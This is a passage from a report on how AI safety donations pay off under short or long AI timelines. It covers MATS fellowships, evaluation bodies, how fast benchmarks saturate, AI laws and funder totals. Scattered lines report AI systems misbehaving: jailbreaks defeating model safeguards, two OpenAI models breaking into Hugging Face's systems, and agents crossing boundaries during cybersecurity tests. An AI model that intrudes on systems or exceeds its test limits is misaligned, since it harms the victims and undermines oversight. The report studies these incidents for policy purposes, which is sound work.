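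The lag varies from person to person. Someone gave Hobbhahn a copy of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, seven years before he started safety research. Kidd came back to the idea of near-term AI around 2020 and was helping to lead MATS by late 2022. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker, went to California in 2022 for a retreat he expected to last three days. He stayed six weeks, taught on a machine-learning course and then became an intern at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

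In reply to a question about timelines, the essay's author said that many people, including some university students, start doing useful work less than a year after they first get involved. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told the author that the field is somewhat better off each year because of capacity-building done in that year or the one before. But the author chose the published stories from people who had started relevant work within the past five years and were already having a visible impact. This leaves out most people who take slower routes, such as someone who joined a student group in 2022 and will do their best work in 2032.

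### How much the programmes changed

The cost of adding a person to the field depends on how many fellows would have entered it without the programme:

cost per additional person = cost per fellow / (share in the field afterwards − share who would have been there anyway)

The table uses Kidd's figures of $40,800 and 80 per cent.

| Share who would have entered anyway | Cost per additional person | Additional people for $10 million |
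|---|---|---|
| None | $51,000 | 196 |
| 40% | $102,000 | 98 |
| 60% | $204,000 | 49 |
| 75% | $816,000 | 12 |

The true share of participants who would have done similar work without the programme could easily be high. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in summer 2026 (MATS, 2026), so those accepted already had strong records. But when MATS asked alumni about its influence in 2024, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is weak evidence, because the figure includes those who answered only "possibly" and people tend to speak well of a programme that paid them and introduced them to their friends.

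Non-response is a smaller but real problem. Only 46 per cent of alumni answered the 2024 survey, and 78 per cent of those who did were doing alignment work. The share among all alumni would be 36 per cent if every non-respondent had left the field, and 90 per cent if they had all stayed. MATS was also looking up its alumni's jobs from public information, which avoids this problem, though someone still has to decide which jobs count as safety work. A different problem with the 2025 survey is that its job categories must overlap heavily, because the table in MATS's analysis places nearly everyone in the newest cohort at an AI safety organisation and also places nearly everyone at a leading AI company.

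MATS calls its understanding of its own impact "more qualitative than it should be" (*Impact Analyst*, 2026). In September it advertised for an analyst to estimate what one more fellow or mentor adds, rather than count successful alumni.

MATS could run a better test using the roughly 63 applicants it put on a waiting list in 2026. It could compare the careers of those who never got a place with those of the fellows who only just did. The two groups are probably similar, because selection is so imprecise. In MATS's analysis, information from the applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test that predicted who got in did not predict those ratings. The comparison would still understate the effect of training if many of those on the waiting list joined a similar fellowship elsewhere.

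A fellowship can also help someone who would have entered the field anyway, by getting them there sooner. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks that knowing people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety may have saved her about six months. This kind of help is worth relatively more if AI arrives early. Suppose a fellowship lets someone start in six months instead of eighteen. If AI arrives in three years, the fellow does 2.5 years of work instead of 1.5, a gain of two thirds. If it arrives in twenty years, the gain is about 5 per cent.

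### Graduates who make AI more capable

Some trainees go on to work on making AI more powerful, which could bring the danger closer. MATS reported in 2024 that 1.4 per cent of respondents, or one person, worked on AI capabilities. It had first published 7 per cent, but lowered the figure after removing people who had attended later programmes or answered too late. Including two late replies would make it 4 per cent. The share seems to have been higher by 2026. In a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS said that eight alumni had safety jobs for every one with a capabilities job.

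In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd discussed how blurred the line is between the two kinds of work. For example, an alignment researcher who makes a model follow instructions better also makes it easier to sell. These counts therefore depend on who does the classifying.

Defenders of MATS reply that safety has far fewer people, so each new one matters more. One commenter imagines 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme adds 500 people to each side, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The argument still holds if the extra capabilities researchers shorten timelines. If 5 per cent more of them make AI arrive 5 per cent sooner, ten years become about nine and a half, but safety researchers do about 14,300 person-years of work in that time, compared with 10,000 without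 the programme. The balance would improve much more at MATS's ratio of 8:1 in favour of safety.

The averages leave out the rare graduate who founds an AI company. Another commenter argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew loosely out of efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that if those companies count as results of capacity-building, it has probably done more harm than good. The essay's author replies that the same efforts created the movement to prevent catastrophe, and that without this movement the world would understand these risks less and have little extra time to prepare. The author adds that so much money now goes into AI from elsewhere that new programmes can hardly speed it up. The second point is stronger for a donor today, since the companies already exist.

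Habryka, another commenter, thinks some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is where a programme sends people. He worries about programmes that place people in positions where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain personal power. He prefers programmes that place them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. A donor can apply this test by asking where the last cohort went to work.

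### Too few mentors, and AI that does junior work

Training more people may not produce more research. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, mostly about technical research. Organisations had many talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they hired people who needed little help. To judge candidates, they relied mainly on having worked with them or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague. A fellowship provides that kind of evidence, though some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell whether someone could work independently.

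The size of the field also points to a shortage of jobs. The Longterm Wiki lists about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, including 600 technical staff, whose number was growing by 21 per cent a year. That growth adds about 130 technical staff a year, fewer than MATS alone was training. The original count covered only staff at known AI safety organisations, so it missed many academics and other researchers, and some MATS fellows go into policy. Even so, an extra 245 fellows could easily outnumber the jobs available to them.

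*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations advertised in June. About four of the jobs (6 per cent) were open to people early in their careers, and 46 per cent had senior titles. The sample is small, and organisations fill many posts without advertising them.

AI makes the shortage of experience worse. Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones. Experienced engineers notice when AI has designed a program badly and tell it how to improve, while beginners often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research questions, coordinate AI systems and deal with other people. These are impressions from interviews, and MATS has not formally checked how well its similar report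 from 2024 predicted the job market.

The speed of fellowships may therefore be a temporary advantage. New fellows produce results quickly because they can run experiments on somebody else's research agenda, and AI is becoming able to do the same. The judgement that employers expect to want takes longer to develop. If AI can do a fellow's job by 2029, a place on the 2027 programme yields perhaps a year and a half of useful research, unless the fellow has by then learned to direct the AI.

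One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that about half of the people who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems in research ability. The reader would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. Another commenter replied that people in the field do most of their good by helping others understand the risks, and very little through their research. The first reader agreed that the argument is much weaker for policy and communications, but pointed out that newcomers who can't contribute to research also find it harder to attract mentors.

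For a donor, this favours funding supervision before more places. Kidd wanted to start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, which would be slower than a fellowship but would address the shortage more directly. For policy work, the interviewees recommended placing fellows directly in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks, because much of what they need to know about government can't be learned by reading.

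### Handing unfinished research to AI

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that a research project needing decades of human effort can be worth funding even if AI arrives in three years, because AI systems that can do research could complete projects that humans have started. The more people understand about a project, the better they can direct the AI. Without unfinished projects to hand over, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The essay applies this argument mainly to agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and decide, since work such as interpretability may be useful soon anyway.

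The share of a grant's value that the argument saves depends on how useful an unfinished project is to the AI that inherits it. One commenter thought short timelines probably cut the usefulness of long-term research by a factor of ten. The next table combines this estimate with the earlier discount for a project with a ten-year lag.

| Value that an unfinished project keeps | Total value kept under Ord's forecast | Total value kept under Kokotajlo's forecast |
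|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 27% |
| One tenth | 63% | 34% |
| One half | 80% | 64% |

Using the commenter's figure changes the argument little. But if an unfinished project keeps half its value, the case against long-term research mostly disappears under Ord's forecast and is much weaker under Kokotajlo's.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, provides some of the best evidence on whether short or long timelines are closer to the truth. OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

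A research agenda takes far longer than eight hours to complete. If a project consists of ten consecutive tasks, each taking most of a working day, and any failure ruins the project, an agent with a 35 per cent success rate per task would finish about one project in 36,000 without help. At 90 per cent, it would finish about one in three. The assumption that any failure is fatal is harsh, since agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, but the calculation shows why success on single tasks doesn't yet mean that agents can take over a research programme.

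The trend supports the argument more, because the odds of success on the longer tasks rose about 3.6-fold in seven months. If they kept rising at that rate, agents would complete about 66 per cent of these tasks by May 2027 and 87 per cent by the end of that year. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so part of the rise may not reflect greater ability. Success also varied with the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

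People still supply most of the direction. In September, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also said that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. This fits the essay's argument quite well, since the unfinished work is meant to supply direction that AI lacks. But someone who understands the project also has to be there when the AI takes over the work, so the argument requires funding both the theory and the training of people to supervise its completion.

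AI can now solve some long-standing open problems in mathematics, so a theorist in agent foundations who turns a vague worry about AI into a precise conjecture may get a proof quite soon. But much of the field's difficulty lies in finding the right question. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. A half-finished project in agent foundations is most useful if it states its problems exactly and explains how to recognise a correct answer.

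Somebody must also choose to continue the work. One commenter on the essay argued that AI companies will direct most of the computing power, so a project that their leaders don't respect may never get any. Another replied that outside researchers can use models nearly as good as the best ones as long as at least one company sells access. Access may be expensive. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, $10 million would support about 17 outside researchers for a year. A donor who relies on handing research over should therefore save money to pay for the AI.

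Safety seems to be getting more attention inside OpenAI. By its own rough measure, contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September. OpenAI attributed this partly to new hires and partly to the aftermath of a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Work prompted by an incident is more likely to concern today's agents than the theory of future ones, so the increase is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would take up an outsider's unfinished theory.

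The most damaging objections concern the quality of the work people hand over to AI. A mistaken theory could mislead AI researchers, and the time spent on it might have gone to safety tests or policy. An untrustworthy AI could also exploit a field where people struggle to check its answers. These objections count most against funding a theory only because AI may one day complete it.

Some work is worth starting early however good AI becomes. One commenter gave the example of ageing research, which requires observing slow changes over many years. AI may analyse the observations quickly, but it can't recover observations that nobody made. The same is true of training programmes. If MATS wants to know in 2031 what its fellowships achieved, it has to start now to track the applicants it rejects, for comparison.

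## Records of evaluations and near-term policy work

Donors usually expect model testing and legislation to help soonest. Testing can lead to fixes quickly, and in one case OpenAI repaired flaws within a business day. Laws have taken from one year in California to more than four in the European Union. Much of this work has outlasted the models that prompted it, so some of it could still help if advanced AI arrives late.

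### From funding to a repaired safeguard

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the largest public body that tests advanced models. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's two aims as telling governments about AI's risks and helping AI companies strengthen their systems. By February 2024, it had taken on 23 researchers in about four months and had begun testing models before their release. In April 2024, it tested models already in public use and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, could defeat their safeguards.

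A test like this reduces risk only if the company acts on it. The law firm Burges Salmon describes government tests of OpenAI's products in 2025. The British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI changed the products, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. These tests improved safeguards but did not stop a release, and OpenAI's own staff might have found some of the flaws later.

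Taxpayers paid for those results. The AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year, and a $10 million gift would cover a month or two of a budget that size. The institute's record shows how quickly testing can work, but a donor's money would go to an independent group such as METR, which is funded by donations.

In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024), METR announced that it would receive about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint testing project with the research organisation RAND. In March 2025 METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which found that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. Given its size, the study had probably begun before the money arrived. METR also credits its donors with its first Frontier Risk Report.

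METR's effect on safeguards and rules is harder to trace than the government testers' effect. METR has piloted risk assessments with five AI companies and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which enforces EU rules on advanced models. Both are plausible routes to influence. METR's November report on Anthropic led several forecasters to change their dates that month, but revised forecasts protect people only if someone acts on them.

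METR's fundraising page also states that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. The windfall from Anthropic's staff may therefore crowd other areas of AI safety with funding while leaving METR as dependent as before on donors with no ties to those companies.

### How fast test questions expire

The two best-documented cases, ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, are tests of general ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that, when the test launched, people could solve all of the puzzles, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent. FrontierMath is a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, and its hardest part is Tier 4.

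| Test | Best score at launch | Later best score | Time between the two | Time to go from 10% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 | 8 months | About 6 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months | About 9 months |

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the November score on the standard setup. The model scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The FrontierMath result is from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Epoch AI had revised the FrontierMath questions since the launch, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

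The last column assumes that the odds of a correct answer grow at a steady rate. A test is most useful for comparing models while scores are in the middle, because nearly all models fail at first and nearly all pass later. By this measure, the questions were most informative for only six to nine months.

Rapid progress on benchmarks is a serious problem for a team that builds them slowly. Suppose a donor pays for a test on which today's best model would score 5 per cent, and the team needs a year to write and check it. At FrontierMath's pace, the best model would score about 94 per cent on launch day. The team has to aim for questions far beyond current models or write them much faster.

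Tests of dangerous abilities can go out of date in the same way. It is reassuring if a model can't complete the steps of a cyberattack, but once models can complete them, the test no longer sets an upper limit on what they can do. Old tests keep some value because running them on every new model gives a trend that a new test can't provide. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, charts how models released since 2023 perform on simplified versions of two dangerous tasks, copying themselves and speeding up AI research.

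### What outlasts the questions

METR's measure of task length has lasted longer than the questions in the table because it has no top score. When models master hour-long tasks, METR can add day-long ones, but somebody has to write the new tasks and time people doing them. If the longest tasks in a test are eight times as long as those that models can do now, models will be able to do them after three doublings, which takes 21 months at the rate METR found. A donor who funds a method like this can expect to pay for new tasks every year or two.

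Evaluation software has lasted well so far. Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, an open-source platform for running tests, in spring 2024, and says that governments, companies and academics around the world now use Inspect and related tools. Teams can add new questions to the same platform when models improve, rather than starting again.

Access to unreleased models has survived too, although companies grant it voluntarily and one that dislikes a result could refuse the next test. The institute has had some access since early 2024, through a change of government and its own change of name. In August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Britain's AI minister defended the voluntary system but didn't rule out a law. The question of whether to legislate had become more urgent after AI agents crossed boundaries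 during cybersecurity tests.

Trained testers may soon become much more valuable. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's task force on advanced AI has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Nobody can train an auditor in a few weeks, so the companies will have to hire from existing groups. Some of those groups built their staff and methods with earlier grants for testing models that are now obsolete. If the companies pay the auditors, however, donors may be more useful funding testers who need to stay independent of the companies.

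### From a first draft to legal force

California has acted fastest. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models*. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

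The campaign began before SB 53, with a stricter bill, SB 1047, that Wiener introduced in February 2024, as Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* recounts. Newsom vetoed it and then appointed a working group, whose June 2025 report became the basis of SB 53. A donor who backed the campaign from the start would have had only experience to show for the money at the end of 2024, and would have waited 23 months in all for a legal duty.

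New York's RAISE Act began in the same season as SB 53 but took almost twice as long. BillTrack50's *NY A06453* dates its introduction in the Assembly to 5 March 2025. Both chambers passed it on 12 June, but it wasn't sent to Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December, and she signed it ten days later, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. She signed on condition that lawmakers would amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the final version of March 2026 as closely following California's law, with some additions on incident response, ownership and oversight. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

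The EU was much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

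The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Three serious proposals were pending in Washington in early December 2026. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government testers inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues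 consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, and only the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost at once.

None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

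The next table shows what would happen if a campaign begun in December 2026 succeeded and took as long as each of these. The last two columns give the chance that legal duties would begin before AI arrives, under the two forecasts used earlier in the report.

| Law | First text | Duties begin | Months between | Ord's forecast | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 94% | 83% |
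| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 92% | 75% |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 80% | 46% |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | December 2026 | 18 months after passage | At least 18 | At most 93% | At most 78% |

State legislation therefore keeps most of its value even under Kokotajlo's forecast, provided the bill passes. A law on the EU's schedule takes as long as Ord's book did. If the chance to influence AI ends well before AI arrives, all these figures are too high.

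The SAFE draft also shows that parts of one law can take effect at different times. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the halting power would be available that summer, but most of the rest would not take effect until December 2028. A campaign group with little time left might do better to push for an earlier start date than for another safety requirement.

### What the first laws do in practice

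A law's start date is a poor guide to when it first reduces risk. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months but did not cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener called the narrower law a mistake.

The final bill's definitions help explain the gap. They limit most reportable incidents to those that cause death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which the bill defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that do actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent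 audits that would have begun in 2030.

The EU had broader powers on paper but still learned of the incident late. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The Commission's enforcement powers began the following month. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was describing such incidents as the first real test of the rules.

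SB 53 has been more useful for getting companies to make commitments that outsiders can check. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation remains unproven. Under SB 53, breaking such a commitment can lead to a fine, where otherwise it would be embarrassing at most.

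California's attorney general has also opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement refers to California's laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what SB 53 added.

### What donor-funded groups contributed

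The best evidence that outside groups helped make one of these laws comes from California, where official bill analyses name the organisations that sponsor a bill. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. The Secure AI Project also wrote the main argument for the bill, which matched its provisions to four recommendations from the governor's working group.

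This shows that the three groups took part, but not that the law depended on them. Wiener had already written SB 1047, the governor had asked for expert advice, and Anthropic supported the bill. The analysis also lists 45 other supporters, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Redwood Research. Adding a name to such a list takes little effort and may have changed nothing. To estimate the cost of the law, a donor would need to know what the three sponsors spent and how much weaker the bill would have been without them.

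The evidence is thinner elsewhere. New York's records name the legislators behind the RAISE Act but don't credit outside groups in the same way. In Washington, Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Encode, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter to the Senate on 16 September (ARI 2026). They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and asked Congress not to override stronger state laws.

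Less than three months later, all three federal proposals left stronger state laws in place, and the SAFE AI Act included binding standards. The groups may well have helped, but that summer's AI incidents had also alarmed legislators and voters, and politicians who reached the same conclusions on their own would have written similar bills. The match is a reason for a donor to ask congressional staff whose drafts and advice they used.

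Campaigners can also secure public money for enforcement. California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to require about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. That spending counts as an effect of a donor's grant only if the bill would have failed without the grant.

### Whether near-term policy helps only under early arrival

A law that starts soon can still help if advanced AI arrives late, as long as the law lasts. If a law begins in January 2027 and has a 10 per cent chance each year of being repealed, overridden or made irrelevant, it has about a 28 per cent chance of still working twelve years later. In Cook and Corlouer's model, where influence fades much faster, only about 5 per cent of it would remain by then.

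Under Ord's forecast, roughly half of the chance that this law is in force when AI arrives comes from cases where AI arrives after 2031. Under Kokotajlo's, about a quarter does. A law that lasts even moderately well can therefore help even if AI arrives late, although the risk of 10 per cent a year is a guess. This contradicts the claim that near-term policy helps only if AI arrives early.

The records are too short to test that guess. California's duties have been in force for eleven months and the EU's for sixteen. Both have faced strong opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). New York still finished its law the following March. Illinois also had one by October 2026 (AEI, *Regulating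 the Frontier*, 2026).

Opponents of state AI safety laws have so far won their largest concessions before companies had to comply. California's legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. New York's legislators cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by 90 per cent, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation $3 million instead of $30 million. The cuts came nine months before the law was due to take effect.

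In the EU, an amending law postponed the duties for many "high-risk" AI systems by 16 months, including those for systems used in hiring and credit checks. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* notes that the law rolled back nothing already in force. The National Law Review confirms that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

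Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. Once companies have hired compliance staff and regulators have opened offices, repeal saves less money and attracts more attention. A donor who helps pass a law should therefore keep some money to defend it until it takes effect. Neglect may be a greater danger than repeal. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that threshold could become a poor guide to danger as methods improve. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, but the legislature must approve any changes.

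Early laws can also affect later ones. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California's first choices about enforcement will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for better laws. If so, it may do more good if advanced AI arrives late, when legislators have had time to use the evidence, than if it arrives in 2027. The danger is that a weak law satisfies politicians and displaces a strong one. The stricter proposals in Congress are some evidence against this, but the incidents of 2026 probably did more to produce them than any state law.

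Some policy work does fit the claim. The White House's deadline for hiring auditors took effect within weeks, and a later president could drop it just as quickly. A grant to help companies meet it is useful mainly in the next few years, unless legislators write the auditors' methods into a statute.

### How much early work carries over

Greenblatt claims that work aimed at short timelines transfers well to long timelines. This is much more true of some parts of that work than of others.

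| What the money buys | Record so far | Likely use if AI arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Most informative for six to nine months | A historical trend |
| Testing software | In use since spring 2024 | Good, if somebody maintains it |
| Access to unreleased models | In place since early 2024 | Uncertain while access is voluntary |
| Laws in force | 11 months in California, 16 in the EU | Good, if legislators update them |

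Nothing in the table has lasted three years. The records support the view that work from 2024 is still useful in 2026, and make it likely that much of today's work will still help in 2029. Expecting it to help in 2040 is extrapolation. METR has found that the abilities that matter most are getting harder to measure, so even good testing methods could fail well before then.

Of what near-term policy work produces, experienced people may remain useful the longest, though they don't always stay in the same kind of job. The author notes for *Trust but Verify* give a small sample. One author now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Two have joined Coefficient Giving, another has moved to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. Their knowledge of the law will probably stay useful for years, but it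 is less certain to serve the public as well when they work at an AI company.

The share that carries over matters most to large funders. In the earlier budget example, where early work was half as useful as late work under late arrival, splitting was worthwhile only above $1,325 million. If early work is a quarter as useful, the threshold falls to $550 million. A donor with $10 million is far below both thresholds, but can still choose early work that lasts. Before funding an evaluator, the donor could ask how much of the budget goes to questions about the next model, and how much to software, training and access that the next team can use.

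## How funders have divided their money

What a $10 million gift adds depends on what larger funders already pay for. The main funders expect to give more than three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, but only about a fifth of the money has published records that show how long the funded work takes to produce results.

### Yearly totals

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. It gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

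The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants or looking to donate, is the best overview of the other funders. Many of its figures are guesses based on public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Its own statement |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | Over $60 million | About $350 million | First half of the year, doubled |
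| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | Nothing | About $250 million | Estimate, from $130 million announced by summer |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $20–40 million | Its announced plan |

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gives perhaps $3 million a year. It has not published a payout report for a long time. The bulletin puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million instead of $351 million, probably because it counts all grants from two funds, which may include other kinds of AI work. With the smaller funders it lists, the field's total is about $0.5 billion in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, though this counts some money twice where one funder gives to another.

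SFF's total includes causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 organisations SFF recommended by cause and found that 86 per cent of the money, about $30 million, went to AI.

The bulletin covers no government funds. The nearest public equivalent is Britain's AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year but mainly does testing, not grantmaking.

### Sorting the grants

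This section classifies grants by their stated purpose and the lag before the work they fund produces useful results. A grant is *short-lag* if the lag is up to about two years and *long-lag* if it is about five years or more. It is *mixed* if the lag falls in between or if the money funds both kinds of work. A grant is unclassified if its amount or specific purpose isn't public.

Coefficient Giving's update names four large AI safety grants, worth about $308 million together.

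| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | New organisation for alignment research | Mixed |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Research on controlling AI that may be untrustworthy, among other topics | Fast-paying |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Public data and tests of AI progress | Fast-paying |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million at first | Drawing top mathematicians into AI safety | Mixed |

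By this count, 45 per cent of the named money is for work that produces results quickly, 55 per cent is for a mix of quick and slow work, and none is clearly for slow work. The split depends heavily on how Resolution is classified. Ord counts both new organisations and foundational research as work that takes years to produce results, so a strict reading of his list would put more than half of the money in the slow category.

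The remaining money in Coefficient Giving's expected 2026 total, about $700 million, is unclassified. The share of the total going to work that produces results quickly could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of the unclassified money funds such work, to 83 per cent, if all of it does.

More detailed grant lists don't always show how money was split between short-timeline and long-timeline work, because funders often give unrestricted money. An older list of Open Philanthropy grants includes $37,000 for SecureBio to improve AI benchmarks (quick results), $500,000 for a leadership training programme (a mix of quick and slow results) and $1.6 million in general support for SeedAI. SeedAI can spend its grant, which is three quarters of the money in this small sample, on any of its work. SFF's grants are also hard to classify, because it recommends a sum for each organisation and most organisations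 do several kinds of work. Longview mainly advises private donors on which grants to make, and the OpenAI Foundation's broad headings, such as cybersecurity and model safety, could cover work that takes almost any length of time to produce results.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists teams among the recipients that measure how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks and whether AI helps people attack industrial control systems. Nearly all of this work produces useful results quickly, but the fund has only a little over $10 million, so it hardly affects the total across funders.

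### How timelines affect funders' choices

In 2025, Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving that plans only for transformative AI arriving within a few years. The other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across possible arrival dates. The head of this AI grantmaking writes that their timelines have shortened, partly because of AI companies' revenue growth and partly from using AI every day, but that most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI came late.

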